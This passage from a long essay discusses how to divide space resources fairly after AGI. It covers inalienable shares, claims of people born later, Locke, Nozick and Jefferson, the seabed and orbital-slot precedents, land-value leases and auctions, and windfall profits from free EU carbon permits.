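The LessWrong critic thinks this matters because resources in space can provide longer life as well as luxuries. A second mansion adds little to the first, but a second million years of life might be worth as much as the first million. The number of years available grows roughly in proportion to the energy and matter a person controls, so someone with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade AGI arrived. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so long after the stars have gone out, people with a tiny share of what remains will face a limit on their lifespans.

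Rough figures complicate this argument. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The Sun will emit about 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, enough to power one brain for around 10³⁵ years if someone could store it. A galaxy of 100 billion such stars could power one for 10⁴⁶ years. Other limits may well arrive first. Some theories predict that protons decay, and experiments show only that they last longer than about 10³⁴ years, so owning a thousand galaxies might not let someone live much longer than owning one.

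Most of the reachable galaxies are also too far away for their energy to prolong the life of an owner who stays at home. Because the universe is expanding, a ship that has to come back can go only half as far as one that doesn't, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume. Nothing from the other seven eighths of the reachable galaxies could ever return to Earth. Their energy could run copies of the owner, or a larger version of her if she moved there, which may be worth having but is different from living longer.

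The argument also weakens one of the usual reasons for equality. Utilitarians generally favour equal shares because a poor person gains more from extra resources than a rich person does. But if years of life grow in proportion to resources, a thousand galaxies support the same total years of life whether one person owns them all or a thousand people own one each. The critic's complaint is still serious, but it then has to rest on fairness or on giving priority to whoever has least.

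The critic would make the shares inalienable, so that holders could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already has similar rules. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, most countries ban the sale of organs, and people may not sell themselves into slavery. The critic puts the resources that keep a person alive in the same category.

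A ban on selling shares would block trades that both sides want. A woman who cares only about her village could have sold her galaxy and spent the money there, and the buyer could have filled the galaxy with happy people. One objection is that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, even if only to mine it and send the output home, but the output from most galaxies couldn't reach home.

Transfers would also be hard to define. An owner who may not lease out her galaxy could promise to run it as someone else wishes, in return for a favour on Earth. Preventing this would mean policing the long-distance bargains that Forethought hopes its AI enforcers will make possible. In its example, Earl on Earth spends some of his resources on what Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy does the same for Earl.

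A partial ban on sales looks more promising. Each person could have a share she may never sell, say a thousandth of a Milky Way, or about 100 million stars, and be free to trade the rest. This would prevent people from selling everything during a bad week without forcing them to keep galaxies they didn't want. A few rich people could still collect most of space, so a partial ban addresses the worry about lifespans much better than the worry about power.

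### People who miss the date

Under a closed roll, people born after the cut-off date depend on gifts and bequests. A ban on transfers that covered these would stop parents from passing a galaxy on to their children, but a ban that exempted them would let buyers disguise purchases as gifts.

The main reason for equal shares is that nobody who receives a galaxy made it, which is just as true of someone born a century later. Paine's £15 would have gone to each new group of 21-year-olds, including those born after the payments began. The arguments from simplicity and consent do favour a fixed list, the second because only living people can refuse to cooperate. But they may agree to less than everything. A commenter on *AI 2040* would be surprised if winning the agreement of people now alive required promising them the entire universe.

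Suppose only the eight billion people alive at the start receive shares, and a thousand times as many people come later. About 0.1 per cent of all these people would then own everything. The goatherd and the head of the AI company would each have the equivalent of 2.5 Milky Ways. The goatherd's niece, born a week after the cutoff, would receive no share and, like everyone else who came later, would depend on gifts, inheritance or what she could buy.

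## The case for keeping shares for latecomers

The goatherd's niece was born a week after the cut-off. Nobody chooses their date of birth, so it seems a poor reason to give one person a galaxy and another none. People who defend a cut-off reply that every list needs some date, and that a voting age is just as arbitrary. But a 17-year-old only has to wait a year to vote, whereas someone who misses the cut-off for a closed roll never gets onto it.

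Latecomers also can't bargain. Hasin's *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* describes how landlocked countries fared when states negotiated the law of the sea. These countries could at least own ships and use their neighbours' ports, but they got only a claim to fish that the coastal states didn't want, and no rights to the seabed off other countries' coasts. Hasin concludes that they received rights in proportion to their leverage. People who don't exist yet have no leverage. Parents and grandparents may bargain for their own descendants, but probably not for a stranger's, and hardly anyone would bargain for digital minds that a stranger might build in a thousand years.

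A closed list of shareholders may also exclude nearly everyone who will ever live. This makes the exclusion much more serious, but the number of latecomers isn't fixed. Whoever holds the galaxies will decide how many people to create in them, so the rule for allocating shares partly determines how many latecomers there will be and who they are.

### From Locke to Jefferson

Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) contains the best-known statement of what early takers owe to others. Locke wrote that someone who mixes his labour with unowned land may keep it, at least where "enough, and as good" is left for others. He compared this to drinking from a river, which harms nobody if the whole river is still there. He thought land in America was still plentiful enough for the comparison to hold.

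Locke thought a person could enclose unowned land in America without anyone's consent, but not part of an English village common. The villagers held the common by agreement, and what remained after an enclosure would not be as good for the others as the whole had been. Space may be closer to the village common than to Locke's America, since the Outer Space Treaty already keeps it open by agreement.

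In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick found a difficulty in Locke's condition that people who take from the commons leave enough and as good for others. He imagined Z, the first person to find too little left to take. Y broke the condition by taking the last good piece. But then X had left Y nothing that Y could rightly take, so X broke it too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone back to A, who took the first piece. If the stock is finite and people keep arriving, nobody can ever rightly own any of it.

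Nozick therefore preferred a weaker condition, under which an owner may deprive latecomers of the chance to claim something as long as they end up no worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Schmidtz's farmers, whose ploughs and cheap food benefit people born later, would usually meet this condition. Owners of galaxies might meet it too easily. A latecomer without a probe would get little from an unowned galaxy, so an owner could give her a moon and keep the rest. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with a world where nobody owns the thing, not with worlds where somebody else owns it or everyone owns it together.

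Hillel Steiner later agreed with Nozick that people own themselves but asked for much more on behalf of latecomers. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he argued that everyone has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, and that anyone who holds more owes a payment to people who hold less. He also thought that dead people have no rights, so their estates should return to the common pool. He denied that people who don't yet exist have rights against anyone now alive. On his view, the niece has no claim until she arrives, and her claim is then against whoever holds too much at that time.

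In *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka argues that people may take unowned things only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally good share. He judges how good a share is by how well its holder can live. To extend the rule to later generations, he requires people to ensure that, when they die, resources at least as valuable as those they took become unowned again.

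In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson tried to calculate how long one generation's decisions may bind the next. He began from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and live off what it produces but may not use it up. He then applied a mortality table to an imaginary society and found that half of the people aged 21 or over at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could rightly last longer.

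He also considered the objection that later generations can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal is difficult because factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them and representation is unequal. If a law expires, the people who want to keep it have to pass it again. This is a good argument for time limits on any division of space, because the owners would have both the motive and the means to block repeal.

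*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* includes James Madison's reply that the living have a natural title to the earth "in its natural State only", and that they owe something for improvements the dead have made. In space, that debt would amount to little more than a payment to the builders of the probes.

Jefferson, Steiner and Otsuka all rely on owners dying. If the transition lets people live for millions of years, few estates will return to the pool, and Jefferson's calculation may never give an end date because half the original adults may never die. In the same spirit, a rule could instead expire when newcomers outnumber the people who made it. With no deaths and population growth of 1 per cent a year, that would take about 70 years. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill cites Jefferson's letter and proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people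 renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. A limit based on computation would suit minds that think much faster than humans.

### Whom does a closed roll wrong?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises a problem for anyone who complains on behalf of latecomers. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so small changes in who meets whom, and when, change who is born. Dividing the galaxies would alter nearly every life on Earth. Within a few centuries, closing the roll to latecomers would probably lead to an entirely different set of people than keeping it open. Digital minds would differ even sooner, since their makers would have different resources.

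Suppose Mira is born in 2300, has no share of space, and enjoys her life. Under an open roll she would never have existed, so the closed roll hasn't made her worse off, and it is hard to say whom it has wronged. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It doesn't arise for the goatherd's niece, whose mother was already pregnant with her on the cut-off date, or for countries that exist now but can't yet reach space. The problem is especially awkward for Nozick's condition, which depends on whether an appropriation leaves people worse off than they would have been. Otsuka's rule compares Mira's share with other people's shares, so the closed roll can still violate it.

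Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. He argued that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, even if different people would live in each. But two rules for dividing space would almost certainly lead to different numbers of people, and Parfit never found a principle for such cases that satisfied him.

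Other philosophers reply that people can wrong someone without making her worse off. Gregory Kavka described a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not otherwise have existed and may find life worth living, but the couple have surely wronged it. This example supports Mira's claim only if she has a right to a share of space, as the child has a right to freedom. Defenders of a closed roll deny that she has such a right.

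A better reply for this case is that the exclusion continues after Mira is born. Each time an owner or an AI enforcer turns her away from a galaxy, she already exists, and letting her in would not undo her birth. She can complain about that refusal even if she can't complain about the original rule. This reply works only if someone can still change the rule. If nobody can, the only people who had a choice made it before she existed, so the reply is also a reason to avoid lock-in.

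### Equal treatment or a preference

Most of these arguments support treating latecomers equally, not favouring them. If date of birth is morally arbitrary, being born late can't justify a larger share any more than being born early can. Absent people may need a trustee to bargain for them, but a fair trustee would ask for an equal share. A larger number of latecomers is a reason to hold back more of space in total, but not to give each of them more than a person alive at the start. Locke and Otsuka also ask only that latecomers get shares as good as other people's.

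Giving each latecomer more than an equal share would need another reason. Early owners can invest their shares for centuries before anyone else arrives, but compensating latecomers for this head start is better understood as making the shares truly equal. Giving priority to whoever is worst off would favour latecomers if they arrived with nothing, but for the last two centuries people born later have mostly been richer than their ancestors. Later people may also be wiser, but that is a reason to let them make more of the decisions rather than own more.

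Some considerations favour people alive at the start, who run the risks of the transition and pay for the technology. The case for giving each latecomer a larger share therefore looks weak. But if there are enough latecomers, giving everyone an equal share means reserving almost all of space for them, and people alive at the start may find that hard to distinguish from favouring latecomers.

### Releasing space in stages

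The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests releasing 10 per cent of space now, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium, and so on. The effect depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose there are 20 billion Milky Ways of matter to divide and eight billion people at the start. Suppose also that nobody dies and that everyone alive at each release gets an equal share of it.

| Release of 2 billion Milky Ways | People, at 0.1% growth a year | Milky Ways each | People, at 1% growth a year | Milky Ways each |
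|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 billion | 0.25 | 8 billion | 0.25 |
| After 100 years | 8.8 billion | 0.23 | 21.6 billion | 0.092 |
| After 1,000 years | 21.7 billion | 0.092 | 168 trillion | 0.000012 |

Equal releases do not give early and late arrivals equal shares. With slow growth, someone present from the start collects 0.57 Milky Ways over the three releases, about six times as much as someone who arrives just in time for the third. With growth of 1 per cent, the early arrival gets nearly 29,000 times as much as the latecomer, who still gets about 1.2 million stars.

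Leaving earlier recipients out of later rounds would barely help, because almost everyone in the third round is new. The early releases would have to be much smaller. If planners expected the population to grow by 1 per cent a year and wanted to give the same share to everyone who arrives in the first thousand years, they could release only about 0.005 per cent of space at the start. Each person would get roughly 12 million stars, and nothing would remain for anyone born after that. Digital minds could be copied much faster than this, and then no timetable could keep the shares large.

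The LessWrong critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue would have people allocate the first shell of space, everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth, now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to some future competition or civic process. The first shell contains very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. The tenth has 271 times the volume of the first, but the number of stars grows more slowly than the volume because the Milky Way is a thin disc.

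One advantage of this timetable is that nobody needs a distant shell until ships can reach it, and even light takes 1,000 years to cross each shell. People could also correct a bad rule between rounds. The critic concedes that early owners might use what they already have to win later rounds, so the process would need some adjustment for that. Another drawback is that latecomers would get the most distant resources, most of which could never be brought home, so they might have more than enough without having "as good".

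Delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. The region that ships can reach extends about 16 billion light-years from Earth, and its radius shrinks by about one light-year for each year that people wait. Its volume therefore falls by roughly one part in five billion a year. A thousand-year delay would put about 750 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. People could avoid even that loss by launching probes at once and deciding later who owns what the probes reach.

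### The seabed reserve

Diplomats have already tried to reserve deep-sea minerals for latecomers. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind", and the International Seabed Authority manages it on everyone's behalf. Most commercial interest is in nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

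A policy brief from the International Seabed Authority (2024) explains the convention's "parallel system". A developed country that wants to explore for nodules must propose an area large and rich enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. Experts check the estimate and recommend which part the applicant should get. The Authority keeps the other part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company. Because the applicant does not choose which part it gets, it has a reason to divide the area fairly.

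Most applicants have avoided contributing a reserved area when they could. For metal sulphides, another kind of deposit, the Authority lets them offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead, and every applicant has done so. For cobalt-rich crusts, only one contractor in four contributed an area.

The same negotiations also produced a form of grandfathering. A resolution adopted with the convention recognised "pioneer investors", countries and consortia that had spent at least $30 million on seabed exploration by 1 January 1983, or two years later for developing countries. Pioneers got exclusive rights to explore their sites and priority over every later applicant except the Enterprise for authorisation to mine. Seven registered, from India, Japan, the Soviet Union, France, China, South Korea and a group of mostly eastern European states. In return, they had to give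 up sites too. Six of them supplied about three quarters of the reserved area in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field, which lies between Hawaii and Mexico.

By 2024 seven contractors held 502,411 square kilometres of reserved seabed, and more than 800,000 remained available. Their sponsors were Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China. Singapore and China are odd beneficiaries of a reserve for countries that can't yet compete, because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and China had been a pioneer investor. Part of the reserved seabed that a Chinese state company received in 2017 came from the site China had given up. The areas also aren't proportional to population. Nauru's 74,830 square kilometres amount to about six square kilometres for each of its roughly 12,000 people, while China's slightly smaller area comes to about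 50 square metres per person.

Nauru told the International Seabed Authority that it lacked the money and technology to mine its area alone, and that states in its position would have to work with private firms. It therefore sponsored a company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which received a contract in 2011. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, is the parent of both NORI and the company that Tonga sponsors. Greenpeace International (2026) accuses the firm of exploiting the system to gain access to areas meant for developing countries. But a state that can't mine an area itself can reasonably let a firm do so in return for payment, and whether Nauru has done well depends mostly on how much it is paid.

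The arrangement came under strain in April 2025, when President Trump ordered American agencies to promote seabed mining, including in international waters. The United States has never ratified the convention and licenses its own companies under a 1980 law. The Metals Company applied for American permits through a US subsidiary. The International Seabed Authority (2026) stated in a court filing that one application overlaps the areas that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. Nauru had meanwhile signed a new agreement not to oppose the firm's American applications, except to defend its own rights or reputation. A lawyer for a coalition against seabed mining told RNZ Pacific journalist Fuatai that the agreement also promised Nauru millions of dollars and an option to buy shares if mining went ahead under American law.

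The Authority asked both sponsored companies whether they were helping anyone to take seabed resources outside the convention. They sued over the inquiry in May 2026. The tribunal issued its first orders on 18 July but did not settle the main dispute. Two days later, the Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). Nauru, which officially became Naoero that month, had supported the company's case.

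In September, conservation groups sued the responsible American agency for certifying one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). By October, companies had sought or received American rights to part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the area the Authority had designated for mining there, by Mongabay's calculation in *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026). The Metals Company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority still had not finished its rules for commercial mining.

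The reserve gave small countries something valuable to sell, which first possession would not have done. It has been much worse at keeping resources for people who come later, because today's governments can sign contracts that bind their successors. It also can't stop a powerful country that never joined from taking resources. Hasin adds that the convention reserved only leftovers, since coastal states had already secured most of the accessible oil, gas and fish. A 1994 agreement then removed much of the substance of "common heritage". A reserve in space could also end up with only leftovers if incumbents took the solar system and left latecomers the galaxies that are hardest to use.

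### Satellite positions

Satellites that stay above one point on the equator must share a single ring around the Earth, and they interfere with each other's signals if they use the same frequencies too close together. Many positions in the ring go to whoever files first with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. But since 1988, an ITU plan has also reserved a position and a set of frequencies for each member country, whether or not it has a satellite, and countries that join later can ask to be added. The plan reserves nothing for individual people.

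Hasin attributes the success of the ITU system to scarcity. There were few positions, and without an allocation the participants would have stopped each other's satellites from working. Rich countries therefore needed poor ones to respect the rules. Countries without rockets have no comparable way to interfere with a mine on an asteroid, let alone the settlement of another galaxy.

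## The case for auctioning or leasing the rights and sharing the proceeds

Advocates of auctions would let people use all of a resource immediately, rather than hold part of it in reserve until latecomers arrive, but would charge them for it and divide the money equally. Neither wealth nor being born before a cut-off date would entitle anyone to a free galaxy. The European Union similarly sells many emission permits that it used to give away.

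### Henry George on land

The American economist Henry George made the best-known version of the argument in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). An empty plot in a growing town rises in value while its owner does nothing, because more people want to live and work nearby. George thought this value belonged to everyone. He wanted the state to take the rent, meaning what a tenant would pay for the bare land, and let owners keep whatever they had built or planted.

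George used "land" to mean "the whole material universe outside of man himself", which includes galaxies. They fit his argument well because they are worth nothing until other people develop the means to reach them. His rule would still let probe builders charge for the journey.

George considered having the state take over all land and lease it to the highest bidders. He thought this would be just, but preferred to leave owners their titles and tax away the rent, because confiscation would shock people needlessly and officials who granted leases might favour their friends. Space has no landlords, so the first objection doesn't apply there, and an open auction would partly address the second.

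A charge on a bare resource also does little economic harm. A tax on houses discourages building, but a tax on galaxies would not reduce their supply. *Optimal Taxation of Assets* (2021) applies the same reasoning to radio frequencies and airport slots, provided that the charge does not depend on anything the holder does and is less than the resource is worth to use. On Earth, assessors struggle to separate the value of a plot from the value of the building on it. In space, they could base the charge on a galaxy's mass when the holder received it. Charging for the remaining fuel would be a mistake, because holders could cut their bills by burning it early.

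### Selling or leasing

Suppose a group of asteroids could earn $800 billion a year in rent, and there are eight billion people. If a public agency leases the asteroids and shares the rent equally, each person gets $100 a year. If it sells them outright to buyers who want a 4 per cent annual return, it raises $20 trillion, and each person gets a single payment of $2,500.

A girl born fifty years later gets nothing from the sale unless her family saved the money. Under the lease, she gets $100 a year from birth, or $50 if the population has doubled and rents haven't risen. Latecomers therefore share in the asteroids although nobody has set any aside for them. The lease costs the people alive at the start fairly little. For someone with forty years to live, $100 a year is worth about $2,000 at the same rate of interest, a fifth less than the sale would have paid.

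The agency could also sell the asteroids, invest the proceeds and pay people from the returns, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. But a later government might spend the fund, and the sale price would reflect only what bidders knew at the time. If the asteroids proved ten times as valuable as expected, the buyers would keep the difference, whereas regular rent reviews would pass most of it to the public.

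A lease protects latecomers only if the holder keeps paying throughout its term. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) compared homes sold outright with homes sold on long leases. Leases of 100 years sold at a discount of more than 10 per cent to outright ownership, which is small given that the buyer loses the property after a century. A generation that sold such leases for full payment upfront could therefore spend most of the land's value, leaving the next generation without the land or any rent from it.

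Britain could have done this in Hong Kong, which it was due to return to China in 1997. The 1984 agreement between the two countries let the colonial government grant leases running to 2047. But it limited most new grants to 50 hectares a year and required the colonial government to share the income equally with its successor, after deducting the cost of preparing the land. After the handover, holders of the new leases would also pay a yearly rent of 3 per cent of the property's official rental value. According to a Hong Kong government yearbook, the successor's fund had received HK$150 billion by 30 June 1997.

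This precedent is encouraging because a government with twelve years left saved half its net land income for the next one. However, people born in later centuries would have no ally like China, which bargained for the next government and held half the seats on the commission that monitored the arrangement.

### Leases that holders must keep bidding for

Rents can fall behind the value of a resource, and a holder may block someone who could use it better. The economist William Vickrey's work suggests a solution, which *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) illustrates with flats. In this example, a government owns the flats, auctions one-year leases and divides the rent equally among everyone. Each flat goes to whoever will pay most for it that year.

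Auctioning leases every year discourages lasting investment. If a tenant who had to bid for her flat each year repainted it, other people would bid more for it, and she would have to raise her own bid to stay. She would in effect pay for the paint twice, so she leaves the walls as they are. A firm with a year's lease on an asteroid would likewise build nothing that lasted, and it might also strip the asteroid. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, warn that firms with yearly rights could overfish a fishery or pump too much from an oilfield.

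Their alternative, which they later called a depreciating licence, has no end date. The holder declares a price, pays a fixed percentage of it every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. With a fee of 10 per cent, a holder who declares $1 million pays $100,000 a year. Declaring a lower price would reduce the fee but risk losing the licence for too little. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) point out that this amounts to losing a tenth of the licence each year and buying that tenth back at a price the holder chooses.

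The fee still discourages investment, though less than a yearly auction does. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise the value of an asset from $100,000 to $200,000. She wouldn't invest if a 30 per cent fee left her with $70,000 of the gain, but she would if a 10 per cent fee left her with $90,000. But lower fees also make it cheaper to declare an inflated price and keep better users out.

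Economists who favour the scheme have suggested different rates. Milgrom and his co-authors proposed 10 to 20 per cent a year for radio spectrum, Posner and Weyl proposed 5 to 10 per cent for most assets, and Weyl and Zhang's 2016 paper suggested about 2.5 per cent. Even the lowest rate is a heavy burden on slow projects. If a holder loses 2.5 per cent of her stake each year, she keeps 78 per cent of the payoff from an investment that matures in ten years, but only 8 per cent if it takes a century. Posner and Weyl would refund part of the fee for improvements that an outsider can verify. That could help with a mine, but it is harder to verify the value of a project that won't produce anything for centuries.

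Compulsory sale is another difficulty. Fennell (2019), in *Property Attachments*, criticises Posner and Weyl's plan to put everyone's belongings permanently up for sale. People who loved their home could protect it by declaring a high price, but only if they could afford the fee, and a settled star system might be home to billions of such people. Posner and Weyl suggest starting with newly created rights, which would avoid taking wealth from existing owners. Depreciating licences therefore seem suitable for lunar ice or places to collect sunlight, at least until people live there.

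Distance makes any lease on another galaxy harder to run. Forethought notes that governments fund public goods through compulsory taxes, which would be difficult to enforce across galactic distances. An AI enforcer on a probe sent to the galaxy might be able to compel payment, but rent from most reachable galaxies could never get back to Earth. The holder could pay rent to later arrivals in the same galaxy, but people on Earth would have to take their money before the probe left, which amounts to a sale.

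### What a galaxy might sell for

Bidders' wealth sets a rough ceiling on the price. If people spent all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, on the 20 billion Milky Ways within reach, they would pay $25,000 for each. If they spent only the $260 trillion or so they could readily invest, the price would be $13,000. It could exceed $25,000 only if bidders borrowed money or spent their expected share of the proceeds.

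Selling the galaxies at $25,000 each and dividing the proceeds equally would give every living person $62,500, the world's average wealth. The public would in effect have swapped the galaxies for everything people now own on Earth. No government has attempted a redistribution nearly that large, so the actual price would probably be much lower.

A very low price carries a different risk, because people a thousand years later might decide that the sale was a swindle, cancel it and shoot down the owners' probes. On this reasoning, about $250 a galaxy is the lowest price at which a sale is likely to last. At that price, all the galaxies together would sell for $5 trillion, or 1 per cent of the world's assets, and each person would get $625.

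That is a weak floor, because bidders who feared a cancellation would offer less. A price below $250 could mean that hardly anyone wanted a galaxy, or that bidders expected to lose what they bought. The floor also disappears if AI enforcers make the sale irreversible. Buyers could then keep a bargain forever, so the price would need to be fair from the start.

### Would the rich buy everything?

An auction gives the resource to whoever bids most, and rich people can bid more. It could therefore immediately produce the concentration that *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* predicts from trade in tickets. If everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth, the resource would be divided exactly as under grandfathering by wealth, except that the rich would have paid for their shares.

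Sharing the revenue equally per person changes this somewhat, because poor people can bid with their share. The result is the same as with tradable tickets, so the table uses the same formula.

| Price of a galaxy | Payment to each person | Galaxies held by someone with no other wealth | Galaxies held by someone with 1,000 times the average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $625 | 0.025 | 2,475 |
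| $2,500 | $6,250 | 0.23 | 2,273 |
| $25,000 | $62,500 | 1.25 | 1,251 |

Sharing the revenue therefore pays people for what they give up, but it does little to spread ownership unless the price is high. Another condition in *Dos Capital* is that governments do little progressive redistribution for the indefinite future, and a single equal payment would probably not be enough to stop the best investors from acquiring galaxies.

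Auctioning resources to people with equal bidding budgets would handle differences in taste and distance better than giving everyone identical shares. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined castaways who divide an island by auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are worthless for anything else, and they bid until nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own. In a similar auction for space, one person might spend her whole budget on a single nearby star, while another bought several distant galaxies.

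Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth only while the auction lasts. A billionaire could pay people to bid for him, or buy their galaxies afterwards, and a ban on resale would have the drawbacks of any ban on selling shares. The auction also raises no money, and latecomers have no budget to bid with. Auctioning leases instead, and giving everyone alive at each auction a new budget, would let latecomers bid. It would also partly solve the resale problem, since a buyer's gains would expire with the leases.

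Another option is a cap on holdings. George saw no need for one, because the public would collect the rent no matter how much land one person held. That would share the income, but a landlord who pays full rent on a thousand galaxies still has power over them. A cap of 1,000 galaxies per owner would require at least 20 million owners. The rich could get round it by using relatives, shell companies or copies of digital minds, and keeping the richest bidders out would lower the price and therefore the payment everyone receives. But a cap is the only one of these measures that limits power directly, so it may be worth the lost revenue if someone can enforce it.

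### Paying people in income or in capital

The public could receive its share of the proceeds as regular payments or as ownership of the assets that produce them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares such schemes by how much control they give people. With a basic income, people get cash and can influence the owners of capital only by voting for a government. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf, so the state can also vote as a shareholder. With basic capital, each person owns shares and casts the shareholder votes directly. In an extreme version, people could also switch off some of the machines they own.

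Control matters because people may lose their current means of putting pressure on the rich. Workers can strike, but a strike achieves nothing once robots do all the work, and the state might then stop paying. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports elderly and disabled people whose labour it doesn't need. But they understand why someone would want a stronger guarantee.

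Trammell and Ho argue for giving people shares rather than cash to buy them with, even though cash might seem simpler, because many people might save too little. They add that widespread ownership could also protect people who own nothing, because it makes it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone. A government could limit how much of their capital people may sell, just as it could stop them borrowing against a basic income.

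Income is easier to share with latecomers than capital. An agency that pays out rent can add a newborn to its list by slightly reducing everyone else's payment. If it hands out all the capital at the start, it has to take some back or dilute existing shares before it can give her any. A public fund that owned the leases would avoid this and give her a vote on how to use them once she grew up. But the people who ran the fund could cut her payments in a way that they couldn't if she held the shares herself.

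## How much free permits paid existing emitters

Companies that already use a resource usually object to an auction because it makes them pay for something they have been getting for free. Governments can answer the objection by giving them the rights free, which might make up for their losses or might pay them much more than they lose. The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is a good test because nearly all its permits were at first given away.

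### Why a free permit still raises prices

Even when a power company gets its permits free, using them creates a new cost to pass on to customers, because the company could have sold them instead. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide sells for €20, and a power station emits 0.9 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity. Each megawatt-hour then uses up permits that the company could have sold for €18. If the price of electricity covers only the fuel, the company does better to switch the station off and sell the permits. Its rivals face the same choice, so the price has to rise for them all to keep generating.

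What the company originally paid for its permits makes no difference to this decision, because using a permit means giving up the money from selling it. Economists call this forgone revenue an opportunity cost. Similarly, someone who inherits a flat will ask about as much rent for it as a neighbour who bought one with a mortgage.

The electricity price may rise by less than the full €18. If pass-through, the share of a permit's market value that producers add to their prices, is 80 per cent, electricity goes up by €14.40 per megawatt-hour. A company that gets 90 per cent of its permits free spends €1.80 on the rest and gains €12.60. If it has to buy them all, it spends €18 and loses €3.60. It breaks even when it gets 20 per cent free, because the other 80 per cent cost €14.40.

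In general, if *v* is the value of the permits needed for a megawatt-hour, *p* is pass-through and *f* is the share of permits that are free, the company gains:

*v* × (*p* + *f* − 1)

An emitter breaks even when the share of its permits that it gets free, *f*, equals the share of the permit cost that it can't pass on, 1 − *p*.

| Pass-through | Gain per megawatt-hour, 90% of permits free | Gain per megawatt-hour, no free permits | Free share needed to break even |
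|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €16.20 | €0 | 0% |
| 80% | €12.60 | −€3.60 | 20% |
| 50% | €7.20 | −€9.00 | 50% |
| 0% | −€1.80 | −€18.00 | 100% |

The formula leaves out the sales a company loses when customers use less electricity, and the money it saves by making cheap cuts in emissions. It also assumes that the station emits as much as the one that sets the market price, which is usually the most expensive station running. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) gives typical emissions of 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour for coal and 0.48 for gas. With permits at €20 a tonne, that adds €17 per megawatt-hour to the cost of electricity from coal and €9.60 to that from gas.

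If coal stations set the electricity price and pass on the full cost of their permits, a gas-fired station can buy every permit it needs and still gain €7.40. A nuclear station, which needs no permits, gains the full €17. If gas-fired stations set the price, a coal station that buys all its permits loses €7.40, and it needs about 44 per cent of them free to break even. So some companies would gain from a carbon market even if the government auctioned every permit, and only part of their extra profit comes from grandfathering.

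### What power companies gained

Sijm and his co-authors estimated pass-through from German and Dutch electricity prices in 2005, the market's first year. They subtracted fuel costs from the prices of contracts for electricity to be delivered in 2006, and measured how closely the remainder followed the price of permits. The estimates for peak and off-peak hours were 78 and 80 per cent in the Netherlands, and 117 and 60 per cent in Germany.

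A rate above 100 per cent suggests that something else was also pushing prices up. The researchers suspected gas, which became more expensive that year and sometimes set the German price. The estimates also depend on the period studied. With data from January to July only, the Dutch estimate for peak hours falls from 78 to 38 per cent.

They therefore tried another method, comparing the price of German electricity in each hour with its price in the corresponding hour of 2004, before the carbon market existed. After correcting for the price of coal, they found that the electricity price closely followed the permit price from about February 2005. They concluded that German producers were passing on the full value of their permits. In September, during a public argument about whether companies should charge for permits they had received free, the producers became more cautious for a while. Managers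 then seem to have decided they had nothing to apologise for, and said openly that they were charging for the free permits.

Sijm and colleagues modelled the electricity markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. With permits at €20, perfect competition and unchanged electricity use, the companies' yearly profits almost doubled, rising by €13.6 billion. Higher electricity prices would have brought in €5.9 billion of this even if the companies had bought every permit. The other €7.7 billion came from getting 90 per cent of the permits free. In another version of the model, large producers held back output to keep prices high, and customers cut their use. In that version, the carbon market would have slightly reduced profits without free permits, but the free permits were worth €5.3 billion.

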